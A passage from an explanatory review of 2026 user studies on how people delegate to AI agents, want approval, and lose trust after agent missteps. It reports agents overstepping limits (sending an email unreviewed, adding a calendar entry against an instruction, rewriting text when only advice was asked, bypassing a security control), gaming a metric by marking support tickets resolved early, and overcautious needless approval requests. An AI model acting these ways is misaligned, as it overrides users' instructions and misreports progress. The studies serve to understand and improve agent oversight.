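- Execution is how much of the work the AI does.
- Collaboration is how involved the person remains.
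- Leadership is how far the AI directs the work.
- Authority is who has the final say over important actions.

The designer might want an agent to compare hotels and fill in the booking form, but leave him to submit it. The agent would then do nearly all the execution but have no authority. The copywriter might write the whole newsletter herself and let the agent set her timetable, which gives it some leadership but hardly any execution.

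People's descriptions of what they wanted fit this view. In 66.2% of the 2,156 usable answers, people asked for help or suggestions. In 48.0% they asked the AI to do the task itself, and in 25.6% they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final decision. However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or the last word in only 8.8% of the answers. The others may not have cared, or may have assumed the AI would check with them.

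### Regretting an action that went as requested

An experiment with real software suggests that many people do take it for granted. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented files and a test email account. The students rated each task from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Spread of those answers (standard deviation) |
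|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.27 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 1.39 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 1.39 |

OpenClaw sent the email without first showing it to the student. All 20 students objected, although the task was to have the agent write and send it. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought something should have kept it from sending until a person had reviewed the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, where the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it hadn't acted without approval.

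The email was also the least successful task, so weaker drafts may explain some of the lost trust. But they can't easily explain why the students so strongly wanted the agent to ask first.

The researchers designed the file check as the highest-stakes task, yet it was the one where students least wanted the agent to ask first. The agent only told them which file was ready, and they could check its answer before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people become cautious when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways. Their explanation fits Horvitz's rule, since a wrong recommendation does little harm if the user catches it in time.

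The task accounts for about 30% of the variation in how much students wanted the agent to ask first, and nearly all of that comes from the email task. Students largely agreed about the email but disagreed widely about the other four tasks. Some of the agreement is due to the scale, which stops at 5. Even so, a new agent should probably ask every user before it messages other people, and concentrate on learning how users differ about everything else.

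The regret also shows that the calculation of when to ask can overlook how much the user minds being left out of a decision. In the earlier example, accepting a meeting for the designer was worth 1.25 units more than asking him. If being left out bothers him by more than 1.25 units, the agent should ask, even though he would probably say yes.

### How trust changes after a misstep

Oh and colleagues studied trust over a longer period, in a 30-person study published with PROACTIVITY-GYM. The participants were students and professionals who already used language models several days a week. They read records of imaginary users' weeks with an agent. On days 2, 4 and 7, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the agent if they were the user.

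In one record, the user tells the agent to always ask before adding a study session to her calendar. It asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking. The time is free and the details are correct, so the agent's only fault is ignoring her instruction.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had been going as far as the user wanted misjudged how far to go, and rose by 1.27 points when an agent returned to what the user wanted. When an agent acted well, made one misstep and then acted well again, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start, even though participants rated the last action as highly appropriate, at 4.71.

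This incomplete recovery may be reasonable, because an agent that has followed its instructions two times out of three has a worse record than one that was given instructions once and followed them. The study covers only a week, so it can't show whether a month of good conduct would complete the recovery.

A misstep could also mean asking too often. One participant stopped trusting an agent because it kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. But participants were more tolerant of needless questions than of overstepping, as their choices between pairs of agents show:

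- When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices went to an agent that asked first but left out some details. The alternative acted without asking and got everything right.
- When the user had told the agent to go ahead, only 15.0% of choices went to an agent that did so but left out some details. The alternative asked needlessly and got everything right.

The comparison exaggerates this tolerance somewhat, because in the first case the user could still add the missing details before anything happened. In the second, the agent had already acted without those details.

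### Help now or help overnight?

The same participants considered when an agent should do extra work nobody had requested. In one scenario, the user is finishing a job application and needs 8 points of her AI allowance for it. The agent could write up her work history for the next application, but doing so immediately would leave her only 4.

In scenarios like this, participants accepted correct but badly timed help in only 26.7% of cases. Oh and colleagues contrast this with overnight work that needed correcting the next morning, which participants would accept in 97.8% of cases. That figure comes from a separate question about whether they would use the flawed work instead of producing it themselves. When participants considered the same work at both times, acceptance rose by 67.7 percentage points, to about 94%.

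The low figure isn't very surprising, because most people would turn down help that used up what they needed to meet a deadline. Another comparison is more useful for an ordinary inbox. When immediate help threatened no deadline, used nothing the user needed and took only ten minutes to review, participants still preferred overnight help in 64.4% of cases. Waiting doesn't suit everyone, though. One participant wanted the agent to work while they were available to correct it.

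Scenario ratings like these are good evidence of what people think an agent ought to do. Participants preferred the agent that followed the user's instructions about 90% of the time, even when they would have given different instructions themselves. But they were judging someone else's agent, so we can't tell from their ratings how annoyed they would be with their own or whether they would stop using it. The breach was also easy to spot, because the user had repeated her instruction the day before. A real user in a busy week might not notice an extra calendar entry.

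### Failures in everyday use

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures that people had experienced. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to find cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They identified 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

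Some of these agents misjudged what their users cared about. One user measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets, and it began marking tickets as resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed. Another user wanted only advice on a piece of writing, but the agent started rewriting it. Someone else complained of having to "babysit" an agent so much that the work took several times longer than it would have taken alone.

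The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. They rated needless requests for approval among the least serious, at 1.93 out of 5, and bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24. Across the 23 categories, they expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61). If they are right, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent is respecting its user's wishes.

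People who had experienced a particular failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also more willing to keep delegating. Perhaps a failure seems less frightening once someone has recovered from it, or the failures people had experienced were milder than the ones others imagined. The sample also included only people who still used agents often, so it probably missed people who had given up after a serious failure.

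Participants also had trouble remembering failures. Without help, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. After reading concrete scenarios, they recognised failures from their own experience in 187 of 365 ratings. An agent that asks "Have I done anything you didn't want?" will therefore miss many of its mistakes. It would do better to show its user a few recent actions and ask about each one.

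The number of Reddit posts about a failure had almost no relation to how many participants in this study had experienced it, so the posts don't show how common each failure is. Many of the posts also came from programmers. Mittal and colleagues studied only tasks that users had given to an agent. If a proactive agent ignored the supplier's notice, the operations lead would have no task to complain about, so this kind of study would probably miss that failure.

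Early accounts of the newest personal agents are brief and mostly favourable. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* reports that a dot spotted something the reviewer had completely missed. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) describes setting one up for his business, which excited his partner immediately, though he struggled at first to see what was new. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, notes that Meta's Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but he thinks most people have no idea what to do with such assistants.

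The companies are better placed than reviewers to find out how often the agents misjudge what matters. Ortiz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the limited launch of dots would help the company learn how people use them.

### Do people delegate the way they say they would?

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded people's behavior rather than asking them about it. Seventy-three students completed 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and users. Fifty had an AI assistant that could do the work for them, and half of those were told to rely on it as much as possible.

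The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but the differences between types of operation weren't statistically significant. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when they had to delete something, about the same as when they only had to look something up, and 0.25 when they had to change something.

Differences between individual students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, even among those who were told to rely on it. Dizon and colleagues suspect that people differ in their general readiness to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust. The students may instead have differed in how much they liked typing requests.

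This seems to contradict the OpenClaw experiment, in which the task made a large difference. But the students on the website were deleting invented records, which couldn't harm anyone, whereas an email to a professor at least resembles an action with social consequences. The message counts also don't show whether students checked deletions more carefully. Dizon and colleagues call their result on risk inconclusive.

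None of these studies compares what people say they would delegate with what the same people later delegate to their own agent, but there are signs of a gap. The students who used OpenClaw strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions (an average of 4.60 out of 5), but when Claude Code asked paid testers for approval, most let a dangerous command through. Mittal and colleagues also found that people who had only imagined a failure more often proposed changing an agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it more often proposed rewording their instructions or checking the work themselves.

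How people's wishes change over months is also unclear. In the survey, people who had already used AI for a task tended to want more automation, but they may have tried AI because they already liked automation. In the trust study, a single misstep changed people's ratings within days. An agent should therefore not assume that last month's permission still reflects what its user wants. If it oversteps, it should go back to asking before it takes that kind of action until the user tells it otherwise.
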